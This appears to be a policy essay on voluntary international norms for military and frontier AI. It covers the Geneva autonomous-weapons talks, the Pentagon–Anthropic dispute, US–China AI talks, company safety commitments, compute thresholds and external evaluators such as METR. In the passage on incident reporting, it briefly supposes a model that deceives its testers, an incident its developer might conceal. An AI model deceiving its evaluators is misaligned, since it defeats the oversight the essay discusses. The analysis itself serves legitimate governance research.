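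Several kinds of evidence that exist for other technologies are missing for AI. Nobody counts incidents of careless military use of AI as FireEye counted Chinese break-ins or as ESA tracks dead satellites, so conduct since 2023 cannot be compared with an earlier trend. Many states must review the legality of new weapons, but few publish the results. Ministries do not publish their records of test failures and accidents. Nor has any government released a document showing that it delayed, altered or abandoned an AI system because of one of these norms.

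Governments do publish their policies. The UN Secretary-General's 2025 report collects their own accounts of them, and Britain issued detailed rules on AI for its armed forces in November 2024, a year after the American declaration. These documents are evidence of implementation, but Britain had published its basic policy on military AI in 2022 and was probably heading towards such rules anyway. Pawlak and Rupp acknowledged the same weakness in the evidence from the EU's cyber measures.

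### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2019 its parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. An expert group's later, more detailed draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Several navies have for decades had guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and these arguably fit the description. This helps explain why the large military powers are wary of general prohibitions.

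In September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus. According to a UN transcript, the chair of a later meeting praised the group for agreeing on the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". In other words, the experts had made progress on content by putting off the question of whether the rules would be binding.

The convention's 128 parties took up that question at a conference that opened on 16 November. The chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol. The United States argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons and that guidelines would suffice, and proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. The Red Cross disagrees, arguing that humanitarian law does not sufficiently address their specific risks. As a compromise, Britain, France and Germany suggested negotiating an instrument but leaving its legal status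 open.

Supporters of binding rules far outnumbered opponents. In *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots said that only about a dozen states opposed such rules, and her group counted 130 in favour. Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) puts support at around 100 countries, perhaps because the campaign also counts states outside the convention. But the parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and delegates spent the last night arguing over a few words.

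The outcome, reached on 21 November, resembles the European proposal. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without saying whether it would bind anyone (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). The United States accepted a shorter timetable than it wanted, and supporters of a treaty gave up the commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, while campaigners called it a delay. Both descriptions are fair, because the parties have a deadline for writing rules for the first time, but the states that would have to give up the most can still veto their content. Some observers want to move the talks to a forum without a veto.

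### The Pentagon's refusal of Anthropic's limits

A dispute between the American government and one of its suppliers, the AI company Anthropic, shows how much freedom a leading military power wants to keep over how it uses AI. Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials can use to exclude suppliers from defence contracts.

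Anthropic went to court over two designations made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

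The judges were deciding questions of procurement law and free speech, so neither ruling determines whether armed forces may use AI in these ways. The refusal also does not breach the 2023 declaration, which allows a government to field autonomous weapons if it tests and oversees them properly. In February 2026 a Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides therefore disagreed less about what the government intended to do than about who could hold it to those limits. The Pentagon described the limits as its own policy, which it can change, and would not accept them as a condition that others could enforce.

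A reasonable defence of this position is that no army wants a private company deciding during a war which operations its software will support. That objection does not apply to limits agreed between governments. But in November the United States argued against binding limits of that kind too, in Geneva, so its dislike of being bound seems to be more general.

### American and Chinese talks in 2026

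The United States and China held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and issued no joint statement. They discussed it again when President Trump visited Beijing two years later. The Carnegie Endowment supported putting AI on the agenda, arguing that frontier models had already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that a dangerous model could do harm anywhere, wherever it was built. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reported that the leaders signed nothing. When asked which guardrails they had discussed, Trump said "standard guardrails".

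China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that China and the United States had held a first dialogue on AI within their trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Two days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported an agreement to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)).

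A warning channel is a modest positive norm, useful if each side expects the other to use it. It is currently hard to say what counts as using it properly. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed definition of a serious incident, a government that stays silent can always say the event was too small to report. Outsiders would notice the silence only if they learned of the incident another way.

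### Promises that governments obtained from companies

Because states have set no limits of their own on frontier models, they rely on developers' promises. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at first and 20 by early 2025. Each company promised to publish, before the Paris summit, a framework setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. If it could not keep a model below that level, it would not develop or deploy it. No government has accepted such a direct limit on development.

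By the end of 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored those 12 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, with results from 8 to 35 percent. Almost none had stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. The criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a low score does not in itself mean that a company broke its commitments. The scores also measure only what companies wrote, and a firm with a vague framework could still behave cautiously.

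Evidence about what companies did is more scattered. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing a model months earlier without full safety information. Google said it was honouring them. In February 2026 Time reported that Anthropic had dropped its own pledge never to train a more powerful model without adequate safeguards already in place. The company kept a weaker condition, which depends partly on whether it is ahead of its rivals. The change broke no law, and the governments that had announced the Seoul commitments could object only through public criticism.

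In December 2026 the American government sought voluntary restraint in a more urgent matter. OpenAI and Anthropic had told it that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects banking and private messages. The National Security Agency then asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

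The companies replied on 5 December with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which announced no pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They accepted limits on who may see the findings and on how customers may use the models, but not on the research itself. The public cannot check these limits because the findings are secret. The agency may be better able to check them, although it depends on the companies to tell it what they find.

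Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, objected to slowing the research. She argued for careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A promise by two American companies does not restrain a foreign laboratory that finds the same flaws, and no published rule of the two governments' incident channel requires either government to report them.

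## What voluntary norms could achieve for frontier AI

The norms governments have accepted for AI require too little to show whether stricter ones would work. The older norms on cyber operations, space and nuclear weapons are a better guide, though their record can be interpreted in different ways. Optimists expect states to follow a norm wherever outsiders can see a breach, while sceptics expect this only where states give up little by complying. Gradualists care less about whether states follow a voluntary norm than about whether it later becomes law.

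### The optimist's argument

The optimist reasons as follows:

1. Voluntary norms have held where outsiders could see a breach, as they can with large nuclear tests.
2. Outsiders can see some of what governments and companies do with AI.
3. Norms on that visible conduct would therefore hold too.

The record only partly supports the claim that norms hold better when breaches are visible. Everyone could see the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, yet another followed a year later. The effect of visibility is also hard to separate from how much a norm requires states to give up, since the United States gave up little when it stopped testing nuclear weapons. Visibility probably helps most among states that already want to keep a norm, because each can see that the others are keeping it.

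Outsiders can see some conduct involving AI, such as a model's release, a published safety report, a large data centre under construction or the damage after a cyber attack. But much of what worries people happens earlier and out of public view. A company may use a powerful model in its own research before selling access to it, and an army's launch software never leaves the command post. Anthropic itself concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs".

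The optimist's conclusion also assumes that people will not shift their effort to work that nobody can monitor. Governments that have renounced destructive missile tests can still develop jammers and lasers against satellites. A company that promised to use less computing power to make its models more capable could relabel that work as product development. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that would still cover relabelled work. They would rather restrict some harmless work than exempt work that advances capabilities, and they accept that the boundary will stay fuzzy.

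### The sceptic's argument

Sceptics reply that states have kept voluntary norms only where this meant giving up little of value, and that optimists wrongly credit visibility for this compliance. They argue that frontier AI is so valuable that nobody will hold back alone while rivals carry on.

The claim that past norms held only where states gave up little is mostly right but too strong. China and India both stopped nuclear testing when more tests would still have taught them a good deal. A sceptic who answers that India had its nuclear trade to protect concedes that a good enough incentive can outweigh the value of what a state gives up. The claim also risks circularity, since one can always decide afterwards that whatever a state gave up must have been worth little.

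The relevant value is that of the particular act a norm forbids, not that of AI as a whole. An army can gain a great deal from AI in logistics and intelligence without letting software decide to launch a nuclear missile. The sceptic's point about AI's value is therefore much stronger against limits on developing better models than against limits on particular uses.

Many people in the industry share the worry about rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in late November 2026 that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that Washington is serious about a deal. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much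 longer than America's lead over China, so he expects that international coordination would be necessary. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes the great powers as reluctant to make norms together.

Frontier AI differs from earlier technologies in that a company that loses control of its own model may be among the first victims, whereas a state that hacks a foreign power grid passes the harm on to others. This gives each developer some reason for restraint whatever its rivals do. That reason may not be enough, because a government that expects rivals to run the risk anyway may see little point in refusing to.

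### The gradualist's argument

The gradualist can accept much of the sceptic's case. According to *A UN Effect*, the study of how the EU carries out the UN cyber norms, those norms "do not shape international security through agreement alone", and their effect depends mainly on what governments then do with them. UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026) draws lessons for military AI from the cyber talks, including on accountability and building confidence between states. The gradualist hopes that governments will use voluntary norms as a draft for law, and will pass that law while it still fits the technology.

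A ready draft helps, but the failed space code and cyber treaty had drafts too. Some cyber norms would suit AI better than others. The norm that a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful acts would fit well, because a few countries host most of the companies that build frontier models. The norm on reporting software vulnerabilities could become one on reporting dangerous behaviour in models. The clause on critical infrastructure would keep its loopholes if applied to AI. UNIDIR's *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits* adds that the link between AI and cyber operations does not clearly fit the UN's existing framework.

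Governments may also stop at the voluntary stage. According to Wired-Gov's *UN Norms* (2026), the UN working group's final report on cyber security added little, so the 2015 list is still about as far as states have gone. National law for AI companies is more promising because it needs one legislature rather than worldwide consensus. Amodei has proposed five elements for an American law (Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026): risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with access like that of employees, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace development generally. Anthropic already plans to admit such evaluators voluntarily, so a company's practice would serve as the draft for that part of the law.

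The hope that voluntary norms will arrive in time is the weakest. States took 17 years to get from the UN's first resolution on information technology to the eleven cyber norms. AI companies release several generations of models in a fraction of that time, and a rule that suits one generation may not suit the next.

### Scoring four candidate norms

Governments and researchers have discussed many possible norms for frontier AI, including human control of nuclear launch, refraining from AI-run attacks on critical infrastructure, prompt notice of serious AI incidents, and notice of or limits on the largest training runs. The table lists notice of training runs separately from limits on them because limits would burden developers far more.

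Each norm scores 2 if the answer favours it, 1 if the answer is mixed and 0 if the answer counts against it. The scores are rough judgements of whether a norm would hold and don't measure how much good it would do.

| Candidate norm | Can outsiders see a breach? | Can they identify who did it? | What does a state or company give up? | How many must agree? | What does a breach cost the offender? | Total |
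|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | 0: procedures are secret | 2: each state controls its own weapons | 2: little | 1: nine nuclear-armed states | 0: nothing while it stays secret | 5 |
| No AI-run attacks on critical infrastructure | 1: the damage, but often not the role of AI | 1: usually, after months and with denials | 0: a weapon that several states use | 0: every state with capable hackers | 1: blame, sometimes sanctions | 3 |
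| Prompt notice of serious AI incidents | 1: only if the incident leaks | 2: the developer and its government | 1: embarrassment and some secrets | 2: two states could start | 1: lost trust, or fines under national law | 7 |
| Notice of the largest training runs | 1: the data centre, but not what it computes | 2: the owner | 1: commercial secrets | 2: one state can require it of its companies | 1: fines under national law | 7 |
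| Limits on the largest training runs | 1: the data centre, but not what it computes | 2: the owner | 0: a possible lead in the technology | 1: at least the United States and China | 0: the offender may gain more than it loses | 4 |

Adding the points treats every question as equally important, which is arbitrary. Multiplying the scores instead rules out any norm that scores zero on a question, which leaves only notice of incidents and notice of training runs. Both require disclosure rather than restraint. This fits the record on cyber norms, where governments have put positive norms into practice more readily than prohibitive ones.

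The norm of human control over nuclear launch would probably hold, but mainly because leaders have little wish to hand the decision to a machine. The exception is a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike. The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system to pass on launch orders in that event, though by most accounts a crew still had to act. A state under similar pressure could automate more of the process without outsiders noticing. Governments could make the norm somewhat easier to check by telling each other which steps a person must take before a launch.

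A ban on AI-run attacks may be hard to verify, because investigators can study the damage and the code but may not be able to tell whether a person or a program chose each step. The existing UN norm already covers attacks on infrastructure whatever the tool, so a special rule for AI might suggest that attacks run by people are more acceptable. Porter (2017), in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control*, criticised an earlier attempt to control hacking tools through export rules. Rules about what a tool could do mattered less once attackers had moved to modular programs and to administration software already on their victims' computers. It would probably be better to apply the existing norm to AI and add a duty to keep a person in charge who can stop an operation.

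A norm of reporting AI incidents would resemble the duty to report nuclear accidents that states accepted after Chernobyl. Radioactive fallout crosses borders and reveals the accident, but a model that deceives its testers leaves no such trace abroad, so its developer might be able to keep the incident secret. Someone inside the company would have to be free to report it. Anthropic says the outside evaluators it plans to admit will report incidents, which would help if they can do so without the company's approval.

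### Why a fixed limit on training runs misses its target

Training a model takes an enormous number of calculations, counted as floating-point operations. Regulators have used this count as a rough sign of how capable a model will be, since companies can estimate it before training starts. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and an American export rule used a threshold of 10²⁶.

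Suppose governments agree today that developers should give notice of every training run above 10²⁶ operations, because they worry about what a model of that size can do. Better algorithms will let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale and compared the results with the models' training runs. Their central estimate is that the operations needed for a given capability fall about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall to a fiftyfold fall.

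| If the operations needed each year fall... | Needed today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| not at all | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| sixfold (central estimate) | 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| fiftyfold | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² |

On the central estimate, a developer two years from now could match a model that is worrying today with a training run 36 times smaller than the threshold, and would not have to tell anyone. Ho and colleagues also left out "distilled" models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger one, so a developer who copied a rival this way might need even less computing power. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only three families of Meta's Llama models and assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate for small and large runs.

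Some powerful models already fall below the threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, though the largest may have used more. According to the Chinese technology news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that reliance on this threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the regulators' scope. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵. At a sixfold yearly rate, this tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress.

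Regulators also face pressure in the opposite direction, because companies' largest training runs keep growing. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concludes that regulators who use compute thresholds must either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time.

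Whether to raise or lower the compute threshold depends on its purpose. If governments want to watch the few most advanced developers, they should raise it as training runs grow. If they want to catch any model that could help someone attack a power grid, they should lower it as algorithms improve, and accept having to deal with many more developers. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper that defends such thresholds, avoids some of the difficulty by treating them only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve notice and further testing. It recommends updating them and combining them with other measures.

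### Measuring what a model can do

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies instead use "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It improves with better algorithms as well as more computing power. Companies would adopt common limits based partly on loss and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

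Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in reply and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he listed drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Outsiders would also depend on the companies for the figures, which would be comparable only if the companies tested their models on the same text.

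A regulator could instead use test results, which anyone with access to a model can check. Ho and colleagues combined many benchmarks into one scale and tried using it to detect a sudden acceleration in progress. In simulated data, the scale detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it gave a false alarm 38 percent of the time when nothing had changed. This makes it reliable enough to prompt questions but not to trigger penalties.

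Anthropic's safety policy ties one threshold to the pace of progress. It describes a point at which capabilities advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, plausibly because of AI's own contribution. This threshold tracks the danger more closely than a count of computing operations does. But the people best placed to measure the pace work for the company, which has reasons to prefer one result.

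### What changes when companies build the technology

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons that they built and controlled themselves. Companies build frontier AI, so a norm between states works only if governments then make their companies comply. Notice is therefore comparatively easy to obtain, because a government can require reports from firms without giving up any capability of its own. The same condition separated the norms that became law from those that did not. A government has much more to lose from limits on AI that it uses itself, as the Pentagon's refusal of Anthropic's limits suggests.

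Companies can also spread norms through hiring, a method with no close parallel between states. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that rivals then almost always become interested in the practice. Mowshowitz finds the idea appealing but notes that candidates may cite a practice just to fit in. The method works only for practices that recruits admire and that do not slow a company down much.

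UNIDIR's *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (2026) notes that companies make important design choices long before an army deploys a system. At the military AI summit in Spain that February, UNIDIR (2026) and the UN human rights office launched a voluntary framework for these companies' conduct. A developer that records its tests and designs a reliable way to switch a system off makes it easier for an army to follow the norms its government has accepted. But the army is also the customer, and if it doesn't want these measures, a voluntary framework gives little protection to a supplier that insists on them.

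### Who could play FireEye's part

The best evidence on the 2015 US-China pledge came from FireEye, a private company that had been counting break-ins for its own reasons. Porter, then its chief intelligence strategist, argued that such evidence helps an agreement last. He thought that if nobody had published the overall decline in break-ins, a few ambiguous incidents could have dominated American politics. He believed FireEye's view was representative because its customers included more than half of the 500 largest American companies and it had devices in more than 67 countries. He also thought private firms should inform governments and leave it to them to accuse and punish.

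Security firms could do the same for AI-run attacks on infrastructure, since they would still investigate the victims' networks. AI companies can add information that FireEye never had, because they can see what customers do with the models they host. If an attack runs on a model the attacker controls, neither group can see much of it until it reaches a victim.

For conduct inside the companies, the nearest candidate is METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In 2026 it spent several months inside Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, read its report and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic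 had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders could therefore challenge a company's account with evidence from within it, but METR needed Anthropic's permission to look, whereas FireEye did not need China's.

Auditors could also check how companies use their computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want every company to log each task its chips perform and publish the share of computing power that goes into making models more capable. They say their basic method could not withstand companies determined to cheat during a real slowdown, but stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percentage points. A company that reported using 20 percent might then really be using 26 percent. Audits with that margin of error could enforce a deep cut in the share but not a small one.

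Groups such as Epoch AI work from public information, so they need nobody's consent. Their estimates are useful for tracking trends but can be far off. Kaplan's disclosure showed that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing power behind Claude.

Rival governments would find it hardest to get evidence about each other's developers. No outside evaluator is known to have had the kind of access to a Chinese laboratory that METR has had at Anthropic, and Beijing would have little reason to trust an American organisation that asked for it. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers have published many of their models for anyone to download, so foreign researchers can test those models without the developers' permission. They could not do the same with models that a company keeps for its own use.
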